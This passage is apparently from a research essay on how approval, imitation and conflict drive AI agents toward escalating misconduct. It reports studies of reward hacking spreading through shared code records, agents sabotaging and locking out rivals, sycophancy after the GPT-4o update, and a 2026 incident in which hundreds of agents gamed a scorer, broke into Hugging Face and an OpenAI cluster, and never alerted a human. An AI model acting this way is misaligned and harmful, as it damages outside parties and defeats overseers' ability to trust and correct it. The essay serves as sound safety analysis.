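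The overseers in these experiments also had fixed standards, so the results can't show whether MONA would work with an approver whose standards drift. There is reason to doubt that it would. Farquhar and colleagues stress that the method cannot prevent hacks that earn reward in a single step, such as flattery. A slightly pushier sales email that immediately pleases the manager is one such hack. MONA would remove the incentive to send a mildly pushy email today to get the manager used to worse ones tomorrow, but it would not stop a worker from following a manager whose standard had moved for some other reason.

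Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behavior from examples. The best version prevented the camera trick, but the agent did its job in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained these agents only briefly, so they may have needed more training. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, partly because an agent that can do only what its overseer understands will also miss some good strategies.

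### Requests to cheat

People sometimes refuse a bad request even when they would earn money by complying. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared how often people and AI models refuse such requests. In one experiment, 390 volunteers wrote instructions for an agent that would report the results of die rolls for them. Higher reports earned more money, so telling the agent to cheat could be profitable. Another 975 people acted as agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. The researchers also gave the instructions to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

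In a similar experiment, the agent declared someone's income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, and the models carried out about 60–95%. With no added warning, three of the four models complied with 98% of such requests in the die-roll task.

This is strong evidence for the lost-brakes argument, because the human agents had a personal stake in obeying and mostly refused anyway. In Carlsmith's terms, their inhibition outweighed their ambition. But the sums were tiny, each agent handled a request that someone else had written, and no approver encouraged it to go further the next time. The result shows that these models lacked a brake that many people had, but it does not show escalation. All four models are also now old.

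Developers can use warnings to restrain a model. Köbis and colleagues tried three, each placed either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's request. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the request, worked best. It is also the least practical, because someone has to foresee the specific form of cheating to ban it. GPT-4, the oldest model tested, responded best to the warnings.

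A threat can partly take the place of fear, at least in some models. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested AI merchants that competed for sales and often invented facts about their goods. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals did little. A warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation cut the fabrication rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%.

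Köbis and colleagues also found that people were more willing to cheat when they could give a machine vague instructions. When volunteers reported their own die rolls, about 95% were honest. About 75% remained honest when they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll. When they could instead turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them profit from cheating without spelling it out, much as a superior can set a vague goal and leave the details to subordinates.

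In a further study, volunteers chose among agents after seeing each one's past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Boudry and Friederich's warning about breeders applies to these volunteers because they selected for dishonesty.

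## Experiments on groups of AI agents

An agent in a team can be guided by other agents' work as well as its own instructions. If another agent has cheated successfully, the first may cheat because somebody approved, or only because it now has a working example. Copying regardless of approval is imitation, a third possible driver of bad behavior besides personal stakes and approval. Agents in a team can also interfere with one another's work.

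### One cheat in a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments to separate the effects of approval and imitation. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code that treated test inputs as special cases, and an agent that could not finish was supposed to stop and explain why. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent typically wrote a program that recognized the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

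Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labeled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

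One example of an accepted cheat was usually enough to raise the cheating rate sharply. In gpt-4.1, one example raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. In gpt-5.6-terra, one example raised it from 17% to 58%, and three raised it to 68%.

Copies of one model sometimes make the same choice by coincidence. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Coincidence can't explain Vaid's result, because the model in that experiment rarely cheated when it worked alone.

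In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence told agents what would win approval, but it did not praise anyone or lift the ban on cheating.

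### Approval and imitation pulled apart

Vaid tested how much the label mattered by showing agents the same cheat with different labels in the record. The table combines results from several of these experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, and no explanation of how acceptance works | 6% |
| No cheat, but an explanation of how acceptance works | 44% |
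| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no explanation | 64% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat and the explanation, but no labels | 88% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat and the explanation | 96% |

Seeing an unlabeled cheat was enough to raise the rate from 6% to 64%, and adding both signs of approval raised it to 96%. Explaining how acceptance works also had a large effect when there was no cheat to copy, so either can raise the rate without the other.

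The separation is not perfect, because every agent could run the visible tests, so one that copied an unlabeled cheat could still see it pass. An example in a shared record may also suggest that somebody tolerated it. Vaid looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by measuring how closely its internal activity resembled that of a model that had been told cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the unlabeled one 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but even the unlabeled example seems to have registered partly as permission.

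The copying may also have depended little on social influence. All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 still did when it presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Agents seem to build on whatever working code they find in their context, and to do so only slightly more often when it is attributed to a teammate.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A second agent then saw the cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 34% of these agents still cheated. It is hard to say how many of them the rejected cheat had influenced, because the rate is far above the 7% for lone agents but almost the same as the 33% for team agents who had seen no cheat and knew how acceptance worked.

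### How far the cheating traveled

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the conversation continued from the first problem, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted there cheated again on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the gap disappeared, with rates of 39% and 32%.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether one cheat could spread through a large organization. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

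On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so this kind of contagion depends heavily on the task. Imitation also doesn't explain all the cheating on the first problem. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated without a cheat to copy, compared with none when the record was empty.

These results show that cheating spread, but not that it escalated. Vaid classified each program as a cheat or not, without rating severity, and an agent in the last round did much the same thing as the planted agent in the first.

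### Warnings, and models that did not copy

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating the most. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When a teammate posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating, only 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two. Milgram's subjects were also less likely to continue when two fellow teachers refused to go on.

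Approval made the warnings much less effective. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled and 82% when the record listed it as accepted. So approval both made cheating more attractive and made agents less responsive to objections. The simple model of the loop does not include this second effect.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, found a different ranking with older models and another kind of cheat. After seeing five programs from a cheating teammate, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 16% and GPT-5.5 in almost none. The results do not show that any developer's models are immune.

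### When a cheat grows after the cheater has gone

Hu and colleagues first trained small open models on difficult programming tasks until the models learned to fool a flawed checker. They then used these models to start chains of agents. Each new agent saw programs that the previous agent had written and the checker had passed, so only the first new agent in each chain saw the original model's programs.

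On most tasks, honest solutions gradually crowded out the cheats. On tasks that a model could solve at most half the time, cheating often persisted, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it grew. Hu and colleagues derived a condition for this growth. Suppose each agent sees k programs, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it writes a passing program when none is. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing programs changes like this:

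next share ≈ (kθ / u) × current share

With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and a 40% chance of success without cheating, the factor is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25, and cheating grows. If the agents succeed without cheating 80% of the time, the factor is 0.625 and cheating dies out. A team that stays honest on easy work could therefore cheat more and more on hard work, even if its agents are no more willing to cheat.

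The cheats also changed along the Gemini chains. Comments arguing that the cheat was legitimate became more common and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues showed programs from the sixth agent in such a chain to other models that had failed a task once and were trying again. Llama-3.3-70B never adopted the original cheat in this test, but it adopted the later version in about 17% of cases. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 16% to 83%.

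This comes closer to escalation than anything in Vaid's experiments, although only the excuse for the cheat improved, not the cheat itself. Selection could explain the change without any agent intending it, because a cheat with a good excuse is more likely to be copied, along with its excuse.

Code review reduced the cheating but did not always stop it. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that a program had already passed the automatic check.

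### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model tasks that could not all succeed. Each agent had to convert one server program from Python into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another and protected their own work with increasingly aggressive measures, including shutting rivals out of the system, leaving programs running that kept stopping the rivals' work, and disguising their own programs.

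The agents escalated without an approver. They had no careers, no superiors to fear and nothing to plunder. They had only their tasks, and each agent obstructed the other two by defending its own work. They resemble Mommsen's rival chiefs more than Kershaw's subordinates, because they were not guessing what would please someone.

The result seriously weakens the claim that escalation needs personal stakes, unless finishing the task counts as a personal stake. It also does not prove that approval drives escalation, though earlier training on approval may have made the agents so persistent. Anthropic described the growing severity but did not score each step or report a comparison in which the three tasks were compatible.

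Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict was still unresolved when time ran out, which happened in dozens of episodes. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. More capable agents were not always gentler, since some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before reversing this and making peace.

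Some agents refused to escalate further. In many of the truces, agents left written apologies, removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. These agents' decision to stop is evidence against the lost-brakes argument. Anthropic suspects that success depended on whether a model considered the other agents' goals, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

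Agents sometimes made peace without returning the decision to people. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor its own language, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason.

Anthropic also asked agents to manage jobs on a shared system with limited capacity. Without any other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents may have driven one another to send requests more and more often, or they may have chosen the same bad strategy from the start because they were similar. The published totals do not show which happened.

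### What an AI manager's authority changes

None of the agents in the conflict experiment had a superior. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested what happens when an AI manager can send work back. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Two teams with the same models in the same roles covered each laptop. In one team the manager could only comment, and in the other it could reject a worker's output and order a revision, at most twice. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring an order.

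The workers complied anyway, but mostly by softening what they had written. The median revised draft kept 88% of the old one. Second drafts were 38 words longer on average and contained more words such as "may" and "could". Final reports from teams with a powerful manager had 53% more of these hedging words than reports from the other teams, although the first drafts had been no different.

A panel of five AI judges rated the reports from powerful managers slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed and showed no clear preference. The teams with powerful managers used about 50% more text in total, including their internal messages.

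This is good evidence that a superior can change an AI worker's behavior without offering a career or making threats. But the change was toward caution, and Agachan and colleagues found no progressive drift into worse content. A worker whose output is rejected learns that something is wrong, and hedging is an easy response when it doesn't know what would be right. The experiment does not test a manager who praises bold work over many rounds.

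In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI manager approved too many requests. An AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and the company gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, replacing some of the earlier discounts and free items.

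Anthropic noted that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. A manager that shares an agent's blind spots is less useful as an anchor. Anthropic did not test whether Cash became more lenient over time, so the approval rate may have been high because Cash was lenient from the start.

A manager agent's title may matter less than what the agent can do. When Anthropic had groups of agents build games, naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference to the results.

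Managers also influence a team by choosing which agents get the work. Hu and colleagues gave AI managers a choice of four programming agents for each task and showed them how often each had passed the automatic check. Several managers chose the agent trained to cheat more often than they chose an honest version of the same model when it took the cheater's place. The cheater didn't need ambition to get more work, and in a team that shares code, other agents would see more of what it wrote.

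### Two Claudes in conversation

Two agents can also approve of each other. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's behavior and safety, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given almost no instructions. In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness. They then thanked and praised each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to settle into.

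When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, which kept them from reaching the spiritual stage.

Claudius and Cash drifted in a similar way. They sometimes chatted through the night, and in one exchange the manager celebrated $527 of business as an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT" with an infinite pipeline of further sales. Anthropic eventually used firmer instructions to stop the overnight conversations.

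Scott Alexander offered an early explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. If each copy of Claude has a slight bias toward warmth and returns a slightly stronger version of what it receives, the bias will compound. This resembles the case in the simple model where proposals grow as the standard moves. Sam Bowman of Anthropic thought the explanation was about right in a discussion with his colleague Kyle Fish, published as *Claude Finds God*.

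One of the interviewers, Clara Collier, pointed out that if each copy exaggerates the last message, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it eventually winds down into near silence. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, because the conversations pass through distinct phases. Amplification may explain how the drift begins, but not why it ends.

Later research suggests that each model tends to settle into its own conversational style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. Conversations between copies of the same model ended in a style typical of that model, even when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. When two different models talked, one often influenced the other more than it was influenced. Claude Haiku was especially influential,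 while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. Because these conversations settled, they were not runaway escalation, though Ko and Geiping did not establish what creates the end points.

Newer Claude models settle on different topics when they talk to copies of themselves. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic system card, copies of Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether they were merely performing. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that copies of Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and that 55% of their conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself.

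The drift does not seem to make models more dangerous. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), copies of six models talked for 60 messages and then received harmful requests. The models responded more safely after these conversations. Several reached the bliss state, and they responded most safely after reaching it.

These conversations are evidence that mutual affirmation can push language to an extreme even when the agents have no career at stake and no fear, but they do not show that it can escalate harmful acts. Two agents with a slight preference for risk might amplify that preference instead, though none of these studies has shown this.

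### Sorting the results by driver

Working teams may face several of these pressures at once. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested some of them separately on twelve models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule that large orders must go to suppliers with an environmental certificate, who charged nearly twice as much. With a plainly worded rule and no other pressure, most models complied every time. A manager's demands led to many violations on their own, as did news of how other agents had fared under the rule, which agrees with Vaid's results.

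Threats sometimes backfired. When the instructions mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed, compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% in Gemma 4, while several other models still complied every time. An agent may treat a weak penalty as a fee for disobeying, so developers cannot assume that a threat will deter it the way fear deters people.

The table sorts the main group experiments by their most likely driver. In most of them, training may also have contributed.

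| Experiment | Main driver | Spread or escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid, accepted cheats | Approval and imitation | Spread |
| Vaid, networks without labels | Imitation | Spread |
| Hu and colleagues, chains of agents | Imitation, helped by a faulty check | Spread, with increasingly persuasive excuses |
| Anthropic, incompatible tasks | Conflict of tasks | Escalation, which many agents later ended themselves |
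| Agachan and colleagues, powerful managers | A manager's disapproval | Neither; workers became more cautious |
| Anthropic, two Claudes talking | Mutual affirmation | Escalation of language, which then died down |
| Okamoto and colleagues, purchasing rule | Manager's demands and peers' outcomes, tested separately | Neither; each test was about breaking one rule |

Approval had its strongest measured effect in Vaid's experiments, but the automatic check there applied the same standard in every round. Cash and the talking Claudes are more like the approver in the simple model, because each had a growing history of things it had praised. Nobody tested whether they would have accepted at the start what they accepted at the end, so these cases do not show how far an AI approver's standard can drift.

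## What happened in systems in operation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at exploiting security flaws, but nobody had told them to attack the company. The incident left an enormous record of what the agents wrote to each other and to themselves, although no researcher had planned it as a study of how agents influence one another.

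OpenAI let three outside researchers examine that record at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

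### From a request for help to an attack

The test was a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a named flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In many of the tasks, the named flaw cannot yield the data, so no agent can solve them as intended. The test's designers had not meant to include these tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents isolated from one another.

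On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 had used this unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. The early messages were mostly about solving the tasks, but by July 10 most were about ways to fool the scoring program.

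The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. After an agent found a weakness in the company's systems on July 11, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. Of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

Impossible tasks largely explain which agents were on the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

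The agents went from asking for help to planning to cheat to breaking into another company. This looks like escalation, but nobody has rated these steps on a severity scale fixed beforehand, and the agents may just have gone as far as each new discovery allowed. On July 11, participation jumped from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%, which means the behavior spread to more agents, not that it became more severe.

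### What the joiners were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when joining peaked. It tagged every motive it found in their reasoning, so one agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts at such tasks | 89 |
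| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nothing in the table resembles a career, fear of a superior or a taste for cruelty. Taking credentials is the closest thing to plunder, but the agents mostly took them to pass the test.

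Wijk and colleagues warn that some of the tags may be wrong because they had no time to check them in detail. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' reasons look better than they were. The tags also cover only what agents wrote down, and an agent that joined because all the others had joined might never have mentioned that reason.

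In the same analysis, the main motive appeared to be learning about the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them do either, but hoped to find something interesting and share it with the board.

### A scorer that existed only in the agents' reasoning

The agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it, and submitting that answer would have earned a perfect score. They did not submit it because some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had reached the answer by the wrong method.

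OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Many agents had the correct answer days before the attack, and OpenAI says they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Like Kershaw's officials, these agents were anticipating a superior's wishes. The officials thought Hitler would welcome harsher measures, whereas the agents went to extremes to get around a scorer they thought was stricter than it was. A strict standard can therefore contribute to extreme behavior if nobody can meet it honestly. Albert Forster relabeled Poles as Germans in response to a similar problem.

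The scorer also never responded to anything the agents did during those days, because it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down. Its standard therefore could not have drifted as the attack grew. The score influenced the agents through their expectations of it and through habits from earlier training.

### Other agents as approvers

Approval from other agents arrived much faster. When one agent demonstrated the weakness at Hugging Face, another called the discovery "BRILLIANT", reproduced it and posted the result. The agents that followed had praise, a working example and a new opportunity together, so we can't separate the effect of approval from that of imitation the way Vaid's experiments did. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

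Some agents became managers without anyone appointing them. The most prominent early one had a large computing budget left and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, though it had no power to promote or punish other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, sometimes through other agents.

Leech and Fraser write in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (2026) that agents treated the board as an authority, apparently equal to their developer's instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that was considering running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, recognized that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!"

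That exchange is good evidence that approval can be enough. One word of approval from a peer with no authority and nothing to offer led the agent to stop holding back. But it is a single case that OpenAI chose as an illustration, and the agent was already inclined to run the code before anyone approved.

Other evidence suggests that the agents were still working towards a goal rather than for one another's praise. The prominent early manager sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterward and it may just have run out of budget.

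Showing that the board's standard drifted would require knowing how its members would have reacted on July 8 to what they welcomed on July 11. They did not accept everything even then, as their veto of one tactic, described below, shows.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents took risks that could ruin their own task to learn something useful to the others. For example, they might volunteer for an experiment that would probably end their run. The early manager assigned certain agents as recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little computing budget left.

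The recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own score was already worthless and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain.

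A second agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left. Others told it to sacrifice itself at once. It eventually concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that giving them up was rational.

Both agents gave up their chances of success, which is hard to explain if agents go to extremes only for their own benefit. But both believed they had already spoiled those chances by seeing the answer in a way the scorer would penalize, so they were giving up something they thought they had probably lost.

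An agent with more to lose behaved differently. It had been the first to suggest one kind of risky experiment for learning about the scorer, and several other agents had tried it. It prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission, but removed its contribution to the experiment minutes before submitting. It thought it would probably pass without the experiment, and estimated a more than 10% risk that the experiment would make it fail.

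Here a personal stake restrained agents, much as fear of punishment can restrain an official. Agents that believed they had nothing left to lose were easier to recruit, as the lost-brakes argument would predict. However, these are a handful of anecdotes that AI analysts picked from over a thousand transcripts. The restraint also protected the agent's score but did not protect Hugging Face.

After one volunteer's run ended for good, other agents posted warnings against repeating the experiment, and the group became more careful about trying anything similar. The agents were avoiding a loss to themselves and to the group.

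*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that some agents were willing to give up their scores because their training had rewarded cooperation. A commenter objected that companies typically reward a model for its own answer and don't make it compete with other versions of itself. OpenAI does train models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorized collaboration generalized from that training. This better explains why the agents talked to one another than why some gave up their scores.

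### Refusals that stayed private

The agents generally knew that the attack was not part of their task. Wijk and colleagues found one that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but it kept using stolen credentials.

OpenAI reports that several agents refused to take part in the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical" and reasoned, "We won't." It also reports that some agents acted to stop the transfer of private data. But refusal was rare among the agents that had found the board.

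One objection did change what another agent did. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would amount to manipulating a real person, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email had also helped with a break-in by finding the Hugging Face credentials.

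In Milgram's experiments and in Vaid's, open dissent greatly reduced bad behavior. But most of the refusals that the investigators quote come from private reasoning, which other agents could not read, so an agent that quietly left the board gave the next arrival no warning.

No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report. A few took their concerns to the board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

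This is strong evidence that the agents lacked one check that restrains people. In a conspiracy of 700 people, somebody might well have told an outsider. OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious way to report a problem, which partly excuses them. But agents that had got into another company's servers did not look for a way to reach a person, even when they had just noted that they had no way to do so.

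### The passing score as a stake

An optimist can reply that these agents did have a personal stake in getting a passing score. Nearly all the joiners in the sample sought information about the scorer, and agents weighed the risk of failing much as an employee weighs the risk of losing a job. On this reading, the agents in the incident acted like ambitious subordinates.

This may be right, but it is no more reassuring than counting approval as a stake, which would mean that any model trained on scores has one. Many agents also worked on problems with no clear bearing on their own task, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

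Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, is wary of reading any particular motive into the transcripts, because the same facts would fit a story about an ant colony, a group of students facing a baffling exam, or very gullible intellects with no memories. His simplest explanation is that the models ran without their usual guardrails, believed one another too easily, and were prone to reward hacking. Words such as "sacrifice" and "fairness" may then be weak evidence of what caused the behavior. His explanation doesn't require careers or fear, so it favors the view that approval and imitation can drive runaway escalation without personal stakes.

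The behavior began during training in May, when agents first left notes for one another. OpenAI unknowingly cleared away an earlier message board on July 6, and the research model behind most of the July activity had trained while that board existed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that training had rewarded both cheating and improvised communication in some cases. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received a high score.

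OpenAI then reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. This is one of the few measurements of AI misconduct becoming more serious without becoming more common. It fits the idea that approval reinforces bolder behavior, since the training program had rewarded some of it. The standard for approval did not have to drift, because a scorer that fails to detect cheating can keep rewarding worse forms of it. The model was also becoming more capable, which may have made serious cases easier to carry out.

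The July agents thus arrived with habits that approval feedback in training had helped to form. This strengthens the case that such feedback matters and weakens any claim that the message board alone created the behavior.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from misbehaving peers. OpenAI had also left out the instructions and safeguards that accompany its models in ordinary use. In a later test on ExploitGym, adding the normal ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold in some comparisons. Written instructions can evidently still restrain models strongly. However, the test did not recreate a board with hundreds of agents urging one another on, so it does not show how well instructions would work under that pressure.

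How the attack ended is weak evidence about whether such a process stops by itself. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity then fell steeply, partly because these agents had stopped and partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

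But agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained control of a research cluster before staff began stopping the test runs on July 19. So we can't take the drop in activity as a sign that the agents had met their goals or become more cautious.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

An earlier case at OpenAI involved millions of ordinary users and no attack. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

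According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

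In the simple model of the loop, the developers strengthened approval feedback and weakened an anchor in the same update. OpenAI had also seen some cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. If it did, a user's approval could influence a model through both training and context.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. The people who were supposed to check the effect of user ratings therefore relied on much the same evidence that had been used in training.

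GPT-4o had no career to advance by pleasing anyone, but OpenAI needs people to like its products. OpenAI does not claim in its account that commercial pressure affected the decision, but the case shows how an approver could bring personal stakes into the loop even when the AI subordinate has none.

The incident is good evidence that approval feedback can push a widely used model in a harmful direction, but it was a single step and people reversed it quickly. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which they could do because OpenAI had kept it. The restoration took about 24 hours.

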